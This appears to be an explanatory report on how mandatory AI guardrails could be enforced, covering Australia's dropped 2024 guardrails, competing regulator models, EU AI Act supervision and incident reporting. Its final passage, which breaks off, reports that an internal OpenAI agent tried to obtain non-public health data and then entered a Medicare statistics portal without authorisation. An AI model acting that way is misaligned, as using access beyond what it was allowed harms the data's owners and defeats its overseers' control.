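# Regulator oversight as a way of enforcing mandatory AI guardrails

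## What mandatory AI guardrails are and how they can be enforced

Mandatory AI guardrails are legal duties on organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) where a failure could seriously affect people's rights, safety or livelihood. Most of them govern how an organisation works, requiring it to test its system, manage the risks, ensure a person can step in, and keep records that an outsider can check. Governments, including Australia's, began with voluntary principles that covered many of the same practices. A guardrail is mandatory in practice only if someone can act on a breach, so a law that sets these duties also needs an enforcement scheme.

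The European Union adopted such duties in its AI Act of 2024. In September 2024, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten of its own in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, which drew on the EU's act and a Canadian bill. An earlier consultation had produced broad agreement that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm. The government later dropped the ten guardrails, but they are still a good starting point because the department listed the duties briefly and compared several ways of giving them legal force.

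### Who owes the duties, and for which AI

A developer, which EU law calls a "provider", is an organisation or individual that designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service, including inside its own business. A software firm that builds a tool for screening job applications is a developer, and the employer that runs it is a deployer. One organisation can be both. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, takes on the developer's duties.

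The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted each duty to fall on whoever could act on the risk. Developers hold the training data and can change the model, while deployers know where and on whom the system is used. How a model reaches the deployer also matters, because a developer keeps control of a model it runs remotely for customers, but anyone can modify a model that is released openly.

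The department proposed two ways for AI to count as high-risk. The first depends on how the AI is used. An organisation would assess the possible harm to a person's rights, physical or mental health, and legal position, to groups, and to the wider society and economy, along with how severe and widespread that harm could be. A tool that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would count as high-risk, but one that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets would not. The EU and Canada preferred lists of high-risk uses, which are easier to apply but can cover harmless tools in a listed field. The second way depends on what the AI can do, and would cover every general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, because nobody can foresee all its uses.

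Organisations would judge for themselves whether their use of AI is high-risk, so from the start a regulator would not know to oversee a company that wrongly classes its system as low-risk. Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, a submission to the consultation from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, recommended that a developer or deployer be able to ask an independent authority to review its classification. Reviews on request would do little about careless companies, though they would help careful ones that are unsure.

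### The ten guardrails

Under the 2024 proposal, an organisation that develops or deploys high-risk AI would have to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a strategy for compliance;
2. run a process for identifying and reducing risks;
3. secure the system and manage the quality and origin of its data;
4. test the model or system, and monitor it once it is in use;
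5. make it possible for people to oversee the system and intervene;
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI has produced content;
7. give affected people a way to challenge the system's use or results;
8. share information about data, models and systems along the supply chain;
9. keep records from which third parties can assess compliance;
10. carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the other guardrails, and certify the result.

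Most of these guardrails apply to both developers and deployers but require different things of each. Under guardrail 4, the developer tests the model against measures suited to its purpose, and the deployer monitors the system in use for new risks. Guardrail 7 applies only to the deployer. Under guardrail 8, the developer explains what the system can and cannot do, and the deployer reports incidents to the developer.

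Guardrails 9 and 10, which cover record-keeping and conformity assessment, matter most to an enforcer. An organisation would have to keep records, including design specifications, test methods and results, and descriptions of the data, and give them to the authorities on request. Conformity assessments would take place before the system reached the market and at intervals afterwards. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources left open whether the developer, an outside firm or a public body would carry them out, but any assessor would start from the organisation's own records.

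### An example: the credit-scoring tool

The following example is slightly adapted from a hypothetical case in the submission by Farthing and colleagues. A bank has agreed to extend credit to a small business, subject to a credit assessment. The bank buys an AI scoring tool from a software company to do the assessment. The tool is highly accurate for companies with a turnover above A$10 million. Nobody has tested it on small businesses, and it makes many mistakes when scoring them, more than other tools the bank could have used. It wrongly scores the small business as a bad risk, the bank refuses the credit, and the business loses a significant amount of money.

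The software company is the developer, the bank is the deployer, and the small business is the party harmed. The broken guardrail is number 4, on testing and monitoring. Farthing and colleagues, whose version has no separate software company, fault the bank for using the tool without testing it. The department, however, assigns testing to the developer and monitoring to the deployer. The software company would then be in breach from the day it put the tool on the market, and the bank would also be in breach once it failed to monitor how the tool performed on small borrowers.

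The EU's list of high-risk uses covers tools that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, not companies. The Australian principles were broader, but several of them also referred to effects on "an individual". The example is therefore based on a hypothetical law that also protects small companies, and drafters who want that protection would do well to include it explicitly.

### Why a breach and a harm can come apart

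An outcome duty forbids a result, such as an injury from an unsafe product, while a process duty requires steps that make a bad result less likely. Farthing and colleagues describe the guardrails as essentially process duties, and conclude that an organisation may comply and still cause harm, or fail to comply without causing any.

Both happen easily in the bank example. When a large company applies to the same bank, the tool scores it correctly and it gets its loan. The missing test on small firms is still a breach of guardrail 4, but this customer has nothing to complain about. If the software company had tested the tool properly on small firms and found a low error rate, some creditworthy businesses would still be wrongly refused, but no one would have broken guardrail 4.

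This affects who can usefully enforce the duties. Someone who sues for compensation normally has to show a loss, so there is usually nobody to sue over a breach that has not yet hurt anyone. If the law let people sue over the breach alone, courts could face claims from people with no harm to compensate. The small business does have a loss, but it knows only that it was refused. It does not know that a test is missing, and the bank and the software company hold the records that would show this. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted "practical challenges in questions of proof" among the gaps in existing Australian law. Even with the records, the business might have to show that a proper test would have changed the decision.

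A regulator can avoid most of this. It can ask for the test report before the bank scores any applicants, and order the test if there is no report. That is the strongest reason to put a public body at the centre of enforcement. But enforcing a process duty has a limit, because an order to test the tool does not repay the small business.

Guardrails 6 and 7 are partial exceptions because they require organisations to provide something directly to the affected person. A borrower can discover without technical records that the bank never disclosed its use of AI or that it has no complaints channel, but putting a value on that failure is harder.

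How strict the duties are also affects how easily anyone can prove a breach. Farthing and colleagues recommended that organisations should have to take "reasonable steps" to comply, a standard familiar from Australian online safety law. The software company could then argue that testing on small firms was more than a reasonable developer would do. The standard spares companies from punishment for trivial lapses, but it makes more cases depend on judgement and makes a regulator's published guidance quite influential.

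### The menu of enforcement mechanisms

Farthing and colleagues set out four main ways to enforce the guardrails, which a parliament could combine.

In regulator-led enforcement, an oversight body investigates possible breaches, either after a complaint or on its own initiative. If it finds a breach, it can order the organisation to remedy it, impose a civil penalty (a fine that involves no criminal conviction), or both. The body might be a single regulator for the whole economy, a group of existing regulators each covering its own sector, or a private body such as an industry ombudsman.

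A new cause of action would let a person with a special interest in the matter sue a developer or deployer solely for not complying with the guardrails. Farthing and colleagues called this the most stringent option. They reached no final view but had reservations, because the claimant might have suffered no compensable harm.

A piggy-back provision is more modest. It allows someone who already has another legal claim to use the guardrail breach to support it. For instance, the small business might have a claim that the bank failed to act with the care and skill of a prudent banker, and could point to the missing test as part of its case.

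Criminal offences would expose the officers of a developer or deployer to prosecution. Farthing and colleagues thought this was harsher than necessary to secure compliance, except perhaps where an organisation seriously defied an order from a regulator or a court.

In their submission, Edward Santow and his three co-authors favoured regulator-led enforcement together with a piggy-back provision. The pairing fits the duties well because the regulator deals with breaches whether or not anyone has been hurt, and the piggy-back provision gives some help to people who have been. But the case for it is based on legal design, with no record of guardrail enforcement to support it. The authors were also not complete outsiders, since Santow sat on the temporary expert group that advised the government on high-risk AI.

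Two of their other recommendations are in tension. They proposed that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI be presumed legally liable for its effects unless they can show that someone else was at fault. The small business could then make a claim against the bank, which would have to prove that the software company was at fault to avoid liability. They also suggested that the government consider reducing the liability of organisations that had complied in good faith. That would reward careful companies but could leave less compensation for people they harm.

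### Three ways to write the law

The available enforcement mechanisms depend on the kind of statute that contains the guardrails. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources offered three options, which differ mainly in who would enforce the duties and with what powers.

| Legislative option | Who enforces | Powers and penalties | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend existing laws, sector by sector | Each sector's existing regulator | Those the sector's law already provides | Uneven coverage; some regulators may lack the money, skills or inclination to give AI priority |
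| Pass a framework law with common definitions and guardrails | Each sector's existing regulator, once that sector's law refers to the framework | Those the sector's law already provides | No force until other laws refer to it; gaps between sectors remain |
| Pass a standalone AI act | An independent AI regulator, new or existing, beside the sector regulators | New ones, written for the guardrails | Possible overlap with other laws; setting up the regulator takes time and resources |

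The main issue is whether regulators can act against the developer. Many existing Australian laws bind the business that uses an AI system and give regulators little power over the company that built it. They also tend to apply after harm has occurred. Amended sector laws could require testing before release only in sectors where the law already allows such requirements, as it does for medicines and medical devices. A framework law would standardise the wording of the duties but leave the same limits on regulators' powers. In the bank example, either option might let a financial regulator act against the bank but not against the software company, where the fault began. A standalone act could impose the duty on the software company directly.

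The third option's main drawback is duplication. To address this, the department suggested that a sector's own law could take precedence where it already met or exceeded the standard of the AI act, much as the Canadian bill left medical devices to existing rules. Farthing and colleagues thought that either a framework law or a standalone act could work if carefully drafted. For a standalone act, they preferred the Canadian model to the EU's because it was simpler.

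### From the 2024 proposal to the National AI Plan

The consultation lasted four weeks and closed on 4 October 2024 (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). Alongside it, the government issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard so that organisations could start on similar practices before any law took effect. *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan* (Dogan Kosterit, 2026) reports that the consultation drew more than 300 responses and that industry warned the guardrails could hold back productivity and innovation. The government decided not to proceed with them "at this time".

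Its replacement policy was the *National AI Plan* (2025), which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published that December. The plan aims to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. In the safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, which matters most for enforcement, the department wrote that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and that agencies and regulators would keep responsibility for AI harms within their own fields. New laws would be targeted. The department mentioned minor clarifications to consumer law, work on a modernised privacy act and possible restrictions on apps that generate fake nude images. Regulators were to report gaps in the law as they found them, and the department wrote that "the government will not hesitate to intervene" if broader harms called for more regulation.

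The plan introduced an AI Safety Institute to test AI systems, share information and advise existing regulators. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) put its funding at A$30 million in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* The department did not describe any power for the institute to demand documents or impose penalties, so enforcement stayed with the existing regulators.

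The department did not mention the ten guardrails in the safety chapter, even to reject them. Observers inferred that it had dropped them, and Goldenfein and other legal scholars called the plan a "major reversal".

The law firm Mallesons was more cautious in *Australia's AI plan*, writing that the government had not explicitly ruled out an AI act but that the guardrails would not progress. Dogan Kosterit reports that the Business Council of Australia and the Productivity Commission welcomed the change, while several experts objected that the plan had no clear enforcement mechanism.

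Like the first of the 2024 options, the plan relied on existing regulators using existing powers, but it left out the guardrails they would have enforced. The small business could still bring any claim it already had against the bank, and regulators could still apply financial and consumer law. The plan created no new duty on the software company to test its tool on small firms. The government has since changed course for the most capable systems. In November 2026 it announced a regulator for frontier AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

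## Choosing which body supervises

A guardrail law has to name the body that enforces it. In the credit-scoring example, that choice determines who can demand the missing test on small firms, and whether the same body can act against both the bank and the software company. Governments have four main options: a new AI regulator, an existing regulator with a wider remit, several sector regulators with a coordinator, or an industry ombudsman. Most countries that have chosen have combined these options.

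### One new AI regulator

The main argument for a single regulator is expertise. Few people can judge whether a developer tested a model properly, and a country that spreads them over a dozen agencies may end up with one or two in each. A single regulator can also settle what the guardrails mean, so a software company that sells to banks, hospitals and recruiters would have one answer on what counts as "reasonable steps". Because it covers every sector, it can trace a fault from the deployer back to the developer.

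Parliamentary committees in two countries have leaned toward this approach. In the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI across the whole economy, matching the standalone act that the industry department had offered as its third option. In the UK, Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a single regulator with "the teeth to ensure enforcement" in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

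A new agency costs money and takes time to build. Spain allowed for the time by creating its AI supervision agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the EU had finished the AI Act. A new agency also starts without knowledge of the sectors it oversees. Its specialists could measure how often the scoring tool is wrong about small firms, but a banking supervisor is better placed to judge what error rate a prudent lender would accept.

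The older objection to a single AI regulator is that it would overlap with existing regulators. As Legal Futures reported in *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*, most contributors to a review by the UK's Committee on Standards in Public Life thought one impractical. The committee argued that it "would inevitably overlap" with bodies that have to regulate AI in their own sectors anyway. That review dates from 2020, before companies sold general-purpose models into every sector at once. A single regulator would still overlap with sector regulators in supervising organisations that deploy AI, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no obvious sector regulator for it to overlap with.

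### An existing regulator with a wider remit

A government that wants to act quickly can assign enforcement of the guardrails to an agency that already has investigators, lawyers and court experience. Privacy, consumer and telecoms regulators are the usual candidates because they already work across sectors. Germany's government chose its Federal Network Agency, which oversees telecoms, post and energy networks.

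The danger is that the agency treats AI as a branch of its older work. Privacy law shows how much an existing remit can cover and where it stops. From 10 December 2026, organisations under Australia's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect an individual (Neely, 2026, *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*). The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, reads this duty broadly, so a deployer cannot escape it by having a person review the program's output.

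An existing regulator gains some authority over many deployers of high-risk AI, and the government did not have to create a new agency. But the duty is only to disclose, so a bank could comply by giving an accurate notice about a badly tested tool. The small business, if it is a company, is not an "individual", so refusing it would not trigger the duty. A parliament that picks this model has to widen the agency's legal duties as well as its title. It also has to fund the work, or AI cases will wait behind the complaints the agency already receives.

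### Several sector regulators and a coordinator

Under a sector-led model, the financial regulator supervises AI in banks, the medicines regulator supervises AI in medical devices, and so on. Each knows its industry, has powers over it and can start at once. A deployer deals with a regulator it already knows. If one regulator is weak or too close to industry, that does not undermine enforcement in every sector.

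The UK has relied on this model since 2023, when the government published a set of non-binding AI principles and left existing regulators to apply them. Computer Weekly, reporting on a parliamentary hearing in February 2026, counted at least 13 regulators with remits that touch AI and none dedicated to it.

Oversight by thirteen regulators still leaves gaps, several of which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, identified in an analysis reported by Computer Weekly. Nobody comprehensively monitors recruitment and employment practices. An uneven network of bodies covers education and policing, and no regulator directly oversees many activities of central government departments. The gap in recruitment matters because AI laws commonly treat recruitment as high-risk. Chris Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, also cited recruitment, saying that a rejected applicant may not know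 that AI played a part and has nowhere in the regulatory system to seek redress.

A coordinator should close such gaps, but proposals differ on how strong it should be. In the Lords debate *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report)*, Holmes proposed a small AI authority that would assess the competence of existing regulators, find gaps between them and look after common principles. The Committee on Standards in Public Life had wanted a milder coordinator, an independent statutory body that would identify gaps and advise. It proposed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory unit, for this role. The government never gave the centre statutory independence, and in 2024 it renamed the centre and kept it inside a ministry.

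Britain has a Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which the data protection, communications, competition and financial conduct regulators compare their work, but it is voluntary and cannot make a member take a case. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that people harmed in the gaps will get no redress. The committee also objected that large developers can pass liability down to deployers, who are often weaker and worse placed to prevent harm. A sector-led system does little about that, since most sector regulators have power over the deployer, such as a bank, but not over its AI supplier.

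The committee asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK also has no legal framework for the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. The UK's AI Security Institute tests these models with the developers' consent and is not a regulator. As of November 2026, two UK parliamentary committees considered the sector-led approach inadequate, one because of its effects on individuals and the other because of the risks from frontier models.

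A coordinator would be worth having if, unlike the forum, it could assign a disputed case to one regulator and take on cases that no other regulator has the power to handle. The second power would make it a small AI regulator for those cases, which is probably the best version of this model.

### An industry ombudsman

An ombudsman resolves customers' complaints against businesses, usually free for the customer and faster than a court. Australia's banks already answer to one, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), a private company funded by its member firms. Licensed lenders must belong to it, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. Both individuals and small businesses can complain to AFCA.

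An ombudsman can award compensation, which makes this option attractive to the small business that was refused a loan. But it is a poor way to enforce guardrails, because an ombudsman acts only on complaints and many breaches produce none. AFCA's rules also generally exclude disputes over how a lender assessed credit risk, unless the customer alleges maladministration. The business would have to show that using an untested tool was maladministration, which raises the problem of proof again. The software company is not an AFCA member, so the business could not bring a complaint against it there.

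Industry funding could make an ombudsman less independent. Compulsory membership reduces that risk, because a bank that dislikes a decision cannot take its fees elsewhere. An AI ombudsman that developers joined by choice would lack this protection. An industry-funded ombudsman makes most sense as an addition to a regulator, with a duty to tell the regulator about signs of a wider problem, as the Australian Financial Complaints Authority must do with systemic issues in finance.

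### The objection that existing law is enough

Many in business and government doubt that AI needs a separate regulator or separate legal duties. Discrimination law applies whether a manager or an AI model rejects a job applicant, and consumer law forbids misleading claims in any medium. Such laws are technology-neutral, governing conduct regardless of the tool. A statute about AI has to define a technology that keeps changing, and firms may have to answer to two authorities for the same act. Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, argued in 2025 that the government should first look for gaps in existing law and treat AI-specific rules as a last resort.

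The Australian Government (2026) argued similarly in its response to the Senate committee, comparing AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. The comparison gives the objection little support, because although sector regulators govern how hospitals and factories use electricity, governments also wrote electrical safety standards and appointed inspectors to enforce them on manufacturers and installers.

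The better reply is that some sectors have no regulator of their own. The objection is strong where a capable sector regulator exists, as in banking, because that regulator could learn to examine scoring tools sooner than a new agency could learn banking. But recruitment may have no such regulator. An independent legal analysis that the Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned from AWO, a data rights agency, found that data protection and equality law often failed to protect people in sectors without their own regulator.

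The objection also combines two claims, that existing regulators should do the enforcing and that they need no new duties to enforce. A government could accept the first and reject the second by passing the guardrails into law and having its existing regulators enforce them. Without the new duties, the financial regulator can still examine whether the bank treated its customer lawfully, but it cannot treat the missing test as a breach in itself.

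### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act splits supervision by the kind of AI. National market surveillance authorities, which check products once they are on the market, supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models.

Every member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, and a notifying authority that approves the outside firms which carry out conformity assessments. States can otherwise choose almost any of the models above. Spain uses its new agency, while Ireland has spread the work over a long list of existing regulators. For a high-risk system that a bank uses in its financial services, the AI Act makes the national financial supervisor the default authority, although a state may name another body if it ensures coordination. The Act also normally leaves products that already need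 safety approval, such as medical devices, with the authority that checks them now.

Supervising models separately from the systems built on them can be awkward when a company builds a general-purpose model and also sells a chatbot that runs on it. The national authority would examine the chatbot, but the evidence about its behaviour would lie largely in the model, which only the European Commission could investigate. The 2024 act let the Commission's AI Office supervise a system when the same company had made both the system and the model.

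The EU went further with its "digital omnibus", the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July 2026. The AI Office now has the main responsibility for supervising systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise certain fields, including law enforcement, border control, the courts and financial institutions. The change puts the biggest AI companies largely under one supervisor. But in the more common arrangement, where a smaller firm builds a product on someone else's model, a national authority still supervises the product while the AI Office supervises the model.

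The omnibus also postponed much of what the authorities are supposed to enforce. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment.

| Duties under the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus | Main supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
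| High-risk uses on the EU's list, such as recruitment and personal credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | National authorities |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety law covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | National product authorities |
| Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | AI Office |

Enforcement of other parts of the AI Act began on schedule. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, when new transparency rules also took effect. But that autumn, a financial supervisor still could not treat an untested personal credit-scoring tool as a breach of the high-risk duties.

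Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed the date. When the Commission proposed the omnibus that November, it cited late national preparations and late technical standards as reasons for the delay. Unlike a single agency, supervision divided among national authorities depends on the slowest states. Until a state has named its authority and given it powers, developers there have no domestic supervisor, and authorities in other states have no counterpart to contact.

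### What the GDPR's delays suggest

The EU divided supervision differently in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its 2018 privacy law. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across borders deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main EU establishment. For Meta, Google and several other large technology companies, that country is Ireland. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities, which have four weeks to object. If the authorities cannot agree, a board of all the national authorities settles the dispute by a binding vote.

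The arrangement gives companies one point of contact, but it also left the Irish authority to handle a large share of Europe's most important privacy cases. On the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the campaign group noyb filed complaints about Facebook's and Instagram's legal basis for using personal data for advertising. The Irish authority announced fines totalling €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years later, and only after the board had overruled central parts of its draft decisions. In 2025 the EU passed rules setting deadlines for cross-border cases, normally 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex ones.

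For most AI systems, the AI Act lets any national authority act against a system on its own market, rather than assigning a lead authority. An authority that restricts a system must tell the Commission and the other states, and if another authority objects, the Commission decides. No single country can hold up a case, but a software company selling its scoring tool in ten countries may face ten interpretations of adequate testing, and each authority may wait for another to act first.

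The AI Office's situation is closer to Ireland's. It has no rival authority to wait for, but no other body can step in if it is slow. Its workload includes the most capable models in the world, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit evaluating them has 36 people.

### Australia's regulator for frontier AI

Australia has chosen to create a new regulator for a narrow group of AI developers and leave nearly all others to existing regulators. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the plan on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent entered a government Medicare statistics portal without authorisation. The new regulator would cover every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government defines frontier AI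 as the most sophisticated models at the edge of current capability.

EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists what those companies would have to do:

1. maintain security controls during development and deployment;
2. manage serious risks from their models;
3. permit independent evaluations;
4. report incidents quickly;
5. publish safety and security frameworks;
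6. comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

Several of these resemble the guardrails that the government dropped in 2025, especially those on risk management, security and testing. The list has no counterpart to the guardrails that protected people affected by AI decisions. For example, nothing on it would require anyone to tell a borrower that AI scored their application, or to provide a way to challenge the score.

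Australia's new regulator would monitor compliance and could impose "significant" penalties, while the existing AI Safety Institute would help with technical oversight, as White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* (2026). This would put technical expertise and legal power in separate bodies. The regulator would not have to build its own laboratory, and the institute already has some of the necessary staff. But developers may speak less freely to the institute once its findings can lead to a fine, and the regulator will need a right to those findings to build a case on them.

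There is a reasonable argument for treating frontier developers separately. In a speech on the institute, the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, said that near-term harms and frontier risks "demand different instincts and institutional capability". Near-term harms call for familiar consumer protection, while frontier risks require officials to act before the evidence is complete. A consumer regulator that works from complaints is badly suited to acting that early.

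It leaves a lot of work to the existing regulators. Companies and people who deploy high-risk AI, such as banks, employers and landlords, have no new general duty to test or monitor it. Neither do developers whose products are risky but not advanced. Ministers have instead promised narrower reforms. Fraser, a law scholar at Queensland University of Technology, listed them as a digital duty of care, further privacy reform, workplace safety, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, and a framework for automated decisions by government. Each has its own timetable, and several will fall to different regulators.

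The Office of AI, a new unit in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, might coordinate this oversight. Its stated job is to coordinate agencies and design national AI standards, which the government expects to legislate in early 2027. The department's September consultation, *Getting it right* (2026), covered requirements for large data centres and conditions for training AI models in Australia, but did not propose a coordinator for the regulators that oversee deployers.

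The government set no date for a bill on the frontier regulator and said consultation would come first. Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence delivered its final report two weeks after the announcement. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee made more than 40 recommendations, including a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI alongside the proposed regulator. None of the recommendations was law by late November.

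### Independence and capture

A regulator needs independence from both ministers and the industry it oversees. Ministers may want it to go easy on an industry they are courting. The regulator may also gradually come to serve the firms it oversees, which is called regulatory capture. This can happen because the regulator depends on the firms for information, hires from them and hears from them far more than from the public, and it often involves no corruption.

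A government can create a conflict of interest by asking one body to both promote and regulate an industry. Australia's Office of AI has to write the AI standards and also "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. One office can do both while it drafts policy, but a regulator with both tasks would have a reason to overlook breaches by the companies it was trying to attract. The United States had this conflict in nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress split the two functions in 1974. The EU's AI Office has a milder version of the problem, since it belongs to a Commission that also wants Europe to catch up in AI.

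The risk of regulatory capture differs between the institutional models. A frontier regulator would oversee a handful of wealthy companies that employ most of the people able to check its work. It would meet them constantly, and its specialists could earn many times their public salaries by joining one of them. An economy-wide AI regulator would also hear from banks, hospitals and unions. Sector regulators have the longest relationships with their industries, and these can cause problems even where AI is not involved. In 2019 Kenneth Hayne, who led Australia's royal commission into banking misconduct, criticised the financial regulator ASIC for too readily settling breaches by negotiation with the banks. The government later created a separate authority to assess how well ASIC and its sister regulator perform.

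A body that relies on voluntary access is weaker still. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that cooperation with Britain's AI Security Institute does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. An institute that depends on companies for access also has a reason to avoid offending them.

Legislators can protect a regulator's independence in familiar ways. They can appoint its head for a fixed term, bar ministers from directing individual cases, restrict moves between the regulator and the companies, and require it to publish reasons when it closes a serious case without action. The publication requirement matters most for capture, because a captured regulator does harm mainly by not bringing cases. A parliamentary committee of the sort Australia's inquiry recommended could then review the published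 reasons.

### Who would take the bank's case

Suppose the small business complains that the bank wrongly refused it credit, and the missing test on small firms is discovered. The table assumes a guardrail law that protects small companies, except in the last two rows, which reflect the current legal position in Australia and the UK.

| Model | Case against the bank | Case against the software company |
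|---|---|---|
| One AI regulator | AI regulator, after consulting the financial regulator | AI regulator |
| Existing regulator with a wider remit | That regulator, if its new remit extends beyond its old subject | The same regulator, on the same condition |
| Sector regulators with a coordinator | Financial regulator | No one, unless the coordinator can take the case or the law extends a sector regulator's reach |
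| Industry ombudsman | Ombudsman, if its rules allow the complaint | No one, unless developers must also join |
| EU division | National financial supervisor by default | National financial supervisor or the general market surveillance authority |
| Australia now | ASIC, under existing financial law | No one for the missing test; consumer law may cover misleading claims about the tool |
| UK now | Financial regulator, so far as its rules cover business lending | No one for the missing test |

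The EU row needs a qualification because, from December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk duties would cover the scoring of a sole trader but not of an incorporated business. Even for the sole trader, there could be disagreement about which authority should supervise the software company. Bank systems fall to the financial supervisor under a rule that depends on how a financial institution uses them, but the software company might also supply the same tool to a wholesaler that scores customers for trade credit. Two authorities could then hold the company responsible for the same missing test.

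Australia's planned frontier regulator would not change the scoring tool's row in the table, because the tool is a specialised product far below the frontier and neither the bank nor its supplier would owe any of the six duties.

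## Finding out who is breaking the rules

A regulator cannot order the missing test on small firms until it suspects that the test is missing, and neither the bank nor the software company has much reason to report the omission. Regulators in older fields learn of breaches from registers, incident reports, complaints, whistleblowers and inspections. An AI regulator can use all of these, but they reveal different kinds of breach. Waiting for complaints is the cheapest method, but the evidence so far suggests that it works badly for AI.

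### Registers of high-risk systems

A regulator needs to know which systems exist. Before putting a system on the market for a use that the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk, developers must usually register it in an EU database under Article 49. Systems for critical infrastructure go on national registers instead. The European Commission runs the EU database under Article 71, and anyone can search most of it, but only the authorities can see entries on policing, migration and border control. An entry names the developer, describes the system's purpose and includes the instructions for use. Public bodies that deploy a listed system must also register their use of it.

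A register entry rarely proves a breach, but it can help an official decide where to look. The Act requires the instructions for use to state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. If the Act also covered business lending, an official who found accuracy figures for large companies but none for small ones would have good reason to suspect that the system had not been tested on them. The entry would not show that a particular bank uses the system, because private deployers generally do not have to register. The official would need the software company's customer list to find that out.

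Registers also miss developers who ignore them or wrongly decide that they are exempt. The AI Act partly deals with wrong exemptions by requiring developers to register any system that falls within a listed use, even if they think it poses no significant risk. The Commission proposed dropping this duty in the omnibus, but the Parliament and the Council kept it. Regulators will have a list of companies that exempted themselves, which is an obvious place to look for misclassified systems. But the list won't include systems whose developers think they fall outside the listed uses altogether, because those developers won't register them.

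New York City has had a similar problem with a register of its own agencies' AI. A state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report which tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. That is progress, but nobody can tell from the length of the list how many tools are still missing. A regulator can estimate that number by checking the register against other records, such as public contracts, job advertisements and developers' customer lists.

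Most of these entries will not arrive until the postponed high-risk duties start in December 2027.

### Incident reports

Companies file incident reports themselves after something has gone wrong. Article 73 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to report any "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority in the country where it happened. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

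The developer must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The developer can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Before telling the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could spoil an investigation into the cause. For the most capable general-purpose models, a separate article requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

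These duties work best for sudden, visible failures and would probably not uncover the fault in the credit-scoring tool. If the tool wrongly approves a borrower who then defaults, the bank loses money and investigates. If it wrongly refuses a sound business, the business goes elsewhere and the bank never learns of the mistake. Each refusal looks ordinary, and nobody compared the error rates for large and small firms, which is the only way to see the pattern.

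### The Medicare portal incident

The break-in that prompted Australia's plan for a frontier regulator happened in June 2026, and the government did not hear about it for almost three months. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, broke in while assigned to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on emails and texts tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal run by the agency Services Australia.

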